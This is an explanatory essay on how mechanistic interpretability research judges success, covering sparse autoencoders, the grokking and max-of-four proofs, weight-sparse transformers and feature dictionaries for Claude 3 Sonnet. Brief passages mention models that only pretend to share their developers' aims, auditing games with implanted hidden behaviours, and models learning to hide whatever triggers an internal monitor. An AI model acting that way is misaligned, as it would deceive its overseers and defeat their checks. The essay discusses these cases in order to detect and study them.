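# Success criteria for mechanistic interpretability

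## What mechanistic interpretability is and what would count as success

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the layout of the chain and the training data, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody specifies the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or answer a question. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei borrows Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Olah began one of the first systematic research programmes in mechanistic interpretability and co-founded Anthropic, the company that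 makes the Claude models, which Amodei heads.

Most testing of AI systems is behavioural, meaning that testers supply inputs and record outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that both examines a network's internals and intervenes on them, so that its claims are about causes and not just correlations.

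The field's fullest statement of its own goals is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. Under its practical definition, a person understands a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else useful with that knowledge. Researchers would like to monitor AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour, change what a system does by editing its mechanisms, and predict how it will act in untested situations and when training will produce a new ability. They also hope to make training and everyday use more efficient, and to extract knowledge that people lack. For example, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which no human can do, presumably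 encodes something about proteins that biologists have yet to learn. Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field was still far from most of these goals.

### One sentence through a language model

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a text such as "The capital of France is" and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first replaces each token in the text with a list of numbers, which has thousands of entries in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each list and adds it to that list. The numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations.

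Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layer has two halves. Leaving out a rescaling step, its effect is a sum:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention update + MLP update

The first half contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At the position of "is", a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key computed at each position up to that point. It converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix the information held at those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" brings information about France to the position where the model must produce the next word. The second half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes the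 result through a simple nonlinear function. MLPs often handle factual recall, according to Barez and colleagues, so the step from France and capital to Paris may well happen there.

Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so an investigator can ask how much each head or MLP contributed to the final answer. This is a large part of why transformers can be studied.

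After the last layer, the model turns the activation at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training scores this prediction by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris", the loss is about 0.22 if the model gave it a probability of 80 per cent, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 10 per cent. The average loss over a large amount of text measures how badly the model predicts.

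### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

In image models, a single neuron sometimes has a clear meaning. Amodei describes one that responded to cars and drew on other neurons that responded to wheels, placed below the body of the car. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or component in the activations that stands for something, such as a concept. It is usually a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the more closely an activation matches the pattern, the more strongly the feature is present. One of Amodei's examples is a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating.

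The leading explanation for why a network spreads its concepts out like this is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions will fit if they are 120 degrees apart. The overlap causes interference, since activating one feature disturbs the readings of the other two, but this matters little if the features are rarely active together. With thousands of neurons, a network can fit a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

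If features overlap, researchers need some way to pull them apart, and the most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up one fixed direction for each active feature, in proportion to its strength, to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. The standard training procedure minimises, on average over many activations,

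‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them. For activations of 4,000 numbers, a dictionary eight times as wide has 32,000 entries, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one token. On "The capital of France is" they might include a feature for France and another for capital cities. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning, however. Researchers hope that features which are active only a few at a time will also be ones that people can make sense of, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that this link may fail when the pressure for sparsity is strong.

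Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, attention heads or MLPs, that together carry out a computation. Amodei describes a circuit for answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in which a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing or replacing its activation and seeing what changes. They might set one attention head's output to zero and check whether the probability of "Paris" falls. Zeroing is crude because it can put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and the fall may result only from that. A gentler version, called activation patching, swaps in an activation from a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues,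 researchers run the model on "the capital of Italy is", copy an activation into the run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the activation carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment can't detect information the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could collect activations from sentences about France and from sentences about other countries, train the classifier to separate them, and test it on new sentences. Success would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues treat probes as a source of hypotheses that still need a causal test.

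Steering goes the other way, from the activations to the behaviour, by adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the direction influences talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily comes to mention bridges.

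### Why success needs a definition

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a trained network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Testing is hard because no one designed the mechanisms the network learned, so there is no known answer to check a hypothesis against. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

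This happens easily with the usual way of labelling a feature, in which a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate the feature most strongly and names what they have in common. The same procedure also yields plausible labels for arbitrarily chosen directions. The review cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Their labels were presumably reasonable summaries of the passages, but people can find a common theme in passages even when the network doesn't represent one.

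One remedy is a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a chain of causes from start to finish, and yield predictions that could turn out false. These conditions would rule out a label based on a few suggestive passages, but more than one explanation may still meet them.

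Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined that difficulty in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained it to compute XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accepts either. Their outputs are identical, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed its possible circuits and tested which of them computed XOR on their own. They also took candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, changing the neurons' values to see whether the output changed as the algorithm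 required. Many different circuits passed with no errors. Both of the algorithms they tried also passed with no errors, each in several different places in the network.

A toy network computing one logical function is very different from a language model, and a richer task might allow fewer explanations. But nobody can list all the competing explanations of a large network to check. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic standard that drops the demand for one true explanation and requires only that an explanation support correct predictions or successful interventions. This is defensible, but success then depends on which predictions and interventions researchers choose, and those with different purposes will choose differently.

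Mechanistic interpretability therefore needs a success criterion, a stated test that a method or programme must pass to count as having worked. The field has not agreed on one. Sharkey and colleagues list "how success should be graded" among the questions that still lack thoughtful answers. A year later, Barez and colleagues find that researchers still often validate methods by whether the results look plausible.

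### Four questions for any claimed success

Success criteria differ so much that a good score on one may say little about another. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What is the explanation supposed to explain: a whole model, a single behaviour or a defect?
2. What do researchers check it against?
3. How complete must it be?
4. Which simpler method must it beat?

The target matters because people tend to treat success on one target as success on others. A circuit for completing sentences about capital cities leaves the rest of the model unexplained, and an auditor who finds a hidden goal in a model may know nothing about how it recalls capitals. Researchers have also mostly studied behaviours that are easy to define and analyse, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", so success on one of them is a poor guide to how well the same method would work on a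 behaviour picked at random.

A modest check is whether a feature's label lets someone predict where the feature will be active in new text. Ablation and patching are stronger checks because they test whether the proposed cause has the proposed effect. Researchers can also build a model with a known answer, either by writing a small network's weights by hand or by training a known behaviour into a larger network. Auditing games use the second approach, with one team implanting a behaviour and another trying to find it. These answers are reliable, but the models are partly artificial, and a deliberately implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Other researchers check whether a method is useful on proxy tasks, which stand in for goals nobody can yet test.

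How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require explaining only a few components on a narrow range of inputs. To claim that a model contains no mechanism for helping to make biological weapons, a researcher would need a nearly full inventory of its parts, because any part left out could be the dangerous one. A mathematical proof that a model always behaves in a certain way on a range of inputs would have to cover every input in that range. One measure of completeness is loss recovered, the share of a model's performance that remains when an explanation replaces part of the model.

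Mechanistic interpretability also competes with other methods. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, and they are often easy to use, since an auditor can question the model and read what it writes. White-box tools use the internals, and among these a plain probe takes much less compute than a sparse autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues regard a fair comparison with such alternatives, on real tasks that the researchers have not hand-picked, as the highest standard of evaluation, and say that few studies attempt it. They also quote a stronger objection from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that problems such as unfairness or danger need not have solutions that look like interpretability, and that focusing on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

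The review replies that an interpretability method need not outperform the alternatives yet. If it performs about as well as they do, further progress may make it better, especially on problems where knowing the mechanism should help most. Barez and colleagues identify one such problem, which is establishing that a model lacks a capability. Behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. This is a fair reason to keep working on a method that only matches the alternatives on ordinary tasks, but it is not yet evidence that the method can show that a capability is absent. That would require a separate test that also includes the simpler methods.

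## Complete reverse engineering of a small network

To meet the strictest success criterion, researchers must produce an algorithm that a person can read and that accounts for everything a network does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of this idea in *Zoom In*, where they asked what researchers would learn if they were willing to "spend thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections".

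Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and argued that its individual weights can be understood once we know which features they connect. Their clearest example is a group of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. A curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an earlier detector of the same orientation, laid out as an image, form a picture of the curve, with positive values along the arc. The weights from earlier detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along that arc. Olah and colleagues then wrote weights by hand from this description, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

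Writing the weights by hand is a demanding test, because the researcher can't rely on anything the explanation leaves out. But Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained detectors, and they had covered only a small part of one network. They hoped researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model into statements about circuits, each small enough to check by predicting the effect of editing weights.

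### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough that they could try to reverse engineer all of it. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network received two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 112 and had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. It began to answer unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

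Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Write *P* for the modulus and *w* = 2π*k*/*P* for an angle, where the whole number *k* is the frequency. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input into a list of numbers, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these to get the position of the sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
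3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only at the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results to score each candidate.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency *k* = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of two sevenths of a turn, so the sum has landed on the position of 2. Nothing had to carry out a division, since nine steps round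 a circle of seven end in the same place as two steps. The scores for the seven candidates are then:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. Extra frequencies matter more in the larger network, because with 113 positions and only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

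### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm's implications for particular weights and neurons one at a time. If the account is right, the weights from the MLP to the answers should need only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Those ten directions reproduced the weights with an error under 0.55 per cent of their overall size. The activations along each direction should follow the cosine or sine of the sum, which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of their variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance.

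In ablation experiments, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas. The loss rose by 3 per cent, from 0.00000024, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, while deleting those ten and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a model would score by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

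Together, these tests check that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour and that the network fails without it. But some of the ablations improved the network. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the output cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the trained network also contained something that made its answers slightly worse and that the algorithm does not describe. The replacement test also left in place the 79 neurons that did not fit a formula. Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which is fair if the aim is to explain how the network gets sums right. An explanation of everything the network does would also have to cover what the algorithm leaves out, even though that matters little here.

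The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand why grokking appears suddenly. During training, they tracked the loss with only the five frequencies present and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes, then built the circular mechanism gradually until about pass 9,400. Its performance on unseen pairs hardly moved during this time, so the outputs alone would not have revealed the change. That performance jumped afterwards, as the pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers. However, they could not predict when a jump would occur, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

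The reverse engineering also depended on finding mathematics that suited the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other operations, calls the Fourier method (the decomposition into sines and cosines) elegant but specific to modular addition. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic because not all of them have a known analytical algorithm to look for. The paper measures progress on addition by the number of dominant frequencies, but a better measure for multiplication is how strongly the weights favour sines over cosines or the reverse. Researchers have no comparable body of mathematics for language to help them predict what they will find.

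### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether the residue was small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing that judgement with measurements. They use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number *b*. They then grade the explanation by how much computation the proof needs and how close *b* comes to the true accuracy.

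A proof has to be judged by both the accuracy it guarantees and the computation it needs. Without understanding a small network, anyone can prove almost instantly that its accuracy is at least zero, or find its exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, though the computation this takes soon becomes infeasible as networks grow. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy with little computation, because it lets the prover treat many inputs as one case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging explanations, recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

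Gross and colleagues tried to reverse engineer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP completely. They trained 151 of these networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Given 50, 49, 20 and 3, the head would put about 77 per cent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so the output would favour 50.

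Checking all of the almost 17 million possible inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues then used the network's structure to show that it must be right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This reduced the check to about 34 million operations and still guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy on average. They then used the mechanism itself to shorten the proof further. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, they could group all the numbers well below the maximum and check only the worst case in each group. That proof took about 2 million operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent. Without an algebraic trick for combining two of the terms more carefully, it fell to 34.9 per cent.

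The guarantees fell, even though the networks were no less accurate, because of how a prover must handle whatever the explanation leaves out. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher can replace an unexplained component with something neutral, such as its average value. A proof must hold whatever the component does, so the prover has to give it the most damaging value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

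Small errors in an explanation become a serious problem when there are many of them. Suppose that an explanation describes ten quantities correctly to within 0.1, and that the network's answer depends on their sum. The errors may mostly cancel in practice, but a prover who doesn't know why must allow for all ten having the same sign, for a total error of 1.0, which may be enough to change the answer. Multiplying matrices makes this worse. The attention scores in these networks come from a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well with one simple pattern. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small, because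 the errors have no structure.

Gross and colleagues' results still support the link between proof and understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter in networks that matched the explanation more closely. But these were one-layer networks on a toy task, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. The guarantees would no longer be certain, but they might extend to deeper networks.

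The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the proofs project, has been working on such estimates. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy, derived from the network's structure without running it on examples. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up its surprises in bits. A fact that had an even chance of being false counts as one bit. The explanation is complete if the total, including any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the network.

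Some of the networks had to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For sequences of two, a network with ten parameters made about one error in 13,000, and ARC explained this from the weights using around 40 bits. More than half of those bits came from two near-coincidences, pairs of coefficients that matched to about one part in 2,000. ARC believes it has more or less understood a network with 32 parameters as well, but it has not managed to understand one with 432 parameters that handles sequences of ten.

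Part of that network is understood. A few of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one item left out. ARC built a network by hand on this principle, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy, against 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 neurons, ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it, and the approximations left errors that nobody has accounted for. The work would therefore look like success if the standard were only a handmade copy that performs the task. The trained network has only a few hundred parameters, compared with billions in a commercial model. ARC points out that language models do tasks like this one easily, so a complete account of a language model would have to include something comparable.

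### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can train a network that is easier to explain instead of improving the explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron uses almost all of its possible connections. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, it is harder for a concept to be spread across many places, which should reduce superposition.

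In each of 20 simple tasks, the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

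One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel that carries one number. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the quoted text must end.

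Gao and colleagues put their explanation of a circuit for closing lists to a harder test by using it to predict a failure nobody had seen. A correct prediction of this kind is better evidence than a fit to known behaviour. Python marks a list with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model measured nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The whole network did make this mistake, as did similarly capable dense models.

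None of this amounts to complete reverse engineering of the sparse models. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the components that its description leaves out have another 1,217. This analysis does not establish what those connections do on other text.

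In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied that question without choosing a task first. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of several models, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program for each weight to predict where it matters. The program passed if it picked out no more than half the text, restoring the weight only in those places undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent.

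On fresh text, 15 per cent of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Those two models differ in more than sparsity. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same design, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6 per cent and 1.5 per cent. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the weights left in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. Even among those with a large effect on the models' predictions, only about a quarter passed. The test is also lenient in one respect, because it requires a description of when a weight matters but not of what it contributes.

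Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, sparser weights make a model's circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the model's size improves both circuit size and ability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues report in 2026 that this limit remains. Gao and colleagues do not expect to train a leading commercial model this way or to explain one fully.

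They suggest two ways around the problem. One is to study sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the hope that the same patterns recur in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations, perhaps only for a narrow subject such as deception. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Another trial, on the colon that ends certain lines of Python, had a weaker effect. These trials show that the two models share some information in a usable form, but they fall far short of explaining the dense model.

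### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, the first author of the sparse-transformer study, defends complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay giving his personal view. Others in the field, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, have turned towards work with more immediate uses. Gao first argues that some hypotheses are hard to distinguish by behaviour. A model that shares its developers' aims may act the same as one that only pretends to, and understanding the mechanism could show which it is. He compares behavioural testing to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

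His second argument concerns future systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working. A method found by trial and error may fail without warning.

Gao also denies that the goal is too vague to guide research. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its description predicts, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest such tests that he and others can currently devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to the stronger ones. Gao sees this as room for progress and wants the field to give more credit for rigour. The scores also mean that no method has come close to meeting the goal by its own advocates' standards. His next target is an interpretable equivalent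 of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model (2018). Building it might teach researchers how to approach GPT-2.

One reader commented on the essay that people cannot fully understand a capable model, even in principle, because it absorbs more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question does not help, because being certain of the answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The reader had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but added that settling for them already gives up most of what made the goal ambitious. Even these arguments are difficult to make, for example because of self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher removes one.

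Another reader defended the goal on different grounds, arguing that if developers train a model against a warning signal from its internals, they reward it for hiding whatever set off the signal. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade. This reader thought that existing lines of work could produce useful results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but argues for the goal because the benefit would be large if it is possible.

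## The attempt to list the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Complete reverse engineering requires explaining how a network computes. A less demanding aim is to compile a complete dictionary of the features the network represents and leave the computation for later. Paulo and Belrose note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that many researchers have hoped that sparse autoencoders could supply this dictionary and that having it might let them check claims such as "a model will never lie".

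In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of features for Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. Eight months before the paper, the company's interpretability team had extracted features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model of commercial size.

### What the training minimises

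Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, with one change. They multiplied each entry's strength *z*ᵢ by ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the length of its direction, which made the loss

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

Without the extra factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

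Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). When the network reads "short", both features are present, so the activation is (1, 1). Take a dictionary with one entry for each direction, both of length 1, and set λ to 0.2:

| Strengths of the two entries | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
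| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 1.01 | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The loss is lowest, at 0.38, when both entries are active but slightly weaker than the features they represent. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms SAEs. In this example, the loss would also be lower if the SAE left out any feature present at a strength below 0.1, because the penalty for including it would exceed the improvement in reconstruction.

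Choosing λ is largely a matter of judgement. Templeton and colleagues say they do not know how to balance accuracy against sparsity, or how to tell whether they have done it well. A different form of the penalty improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they could not explain why.

### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Using the average activation as every reconstruction would explain none of it. The 65 per cent figure does not measure how much the unexplained variance affects the model's predictions.

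Templeton and colleagues called an entry dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of entries were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live entries.

The researchers labelled features based on their strongest activations. They then chose four with straightforward meanings and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about a thousand activations of each from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones less so. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. In a fairer sample of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly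 better for the features than for the neurons.

These ratings show that the concept is usually present when the feature is active, but not that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the latter much harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. A list meant for finding every instance of a concept needs much more evidence of this kind.

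The causal tests were more impressive. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and other invalid operations. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message for a nonexistent error. When they forced it to a negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the feature is related to errors in code, although the researchers suspect that many other features represent errors too.

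### Missing boroughs and rare concepts

Sonnet can name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues gave it the name of each borough and took the five features most active at the end. Sonnet described what those features responded to, and a person judged whether any description identified the borough. Even in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

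Many concepts lacked their own feature because they were rare in the training data. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 to 200 concepts in each category with how often their names appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. With 12 million working entries, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to have an even chance of including a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The SAE may still preserve information about such a concept by combining other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would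 together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They believed that finding the features in every layer with the same method would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had taken.

In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million appears to be the size of the largest dictionary, including its dead entries. He does not explain how he estimated the billion. If it is right, the dictionary's 12 million working entries would cover little more than 1 per cent of the concepts in a small model, and Sonnet was not small. Templeton and colleagues did not estimate the total, and doubted whether getting all the features was the right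 way to frame the problem.

### Features that split or go missing

The number of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two more specific features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contained features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes. The larger dictionaries therefore both added new concepts and divided existing ones more finely.

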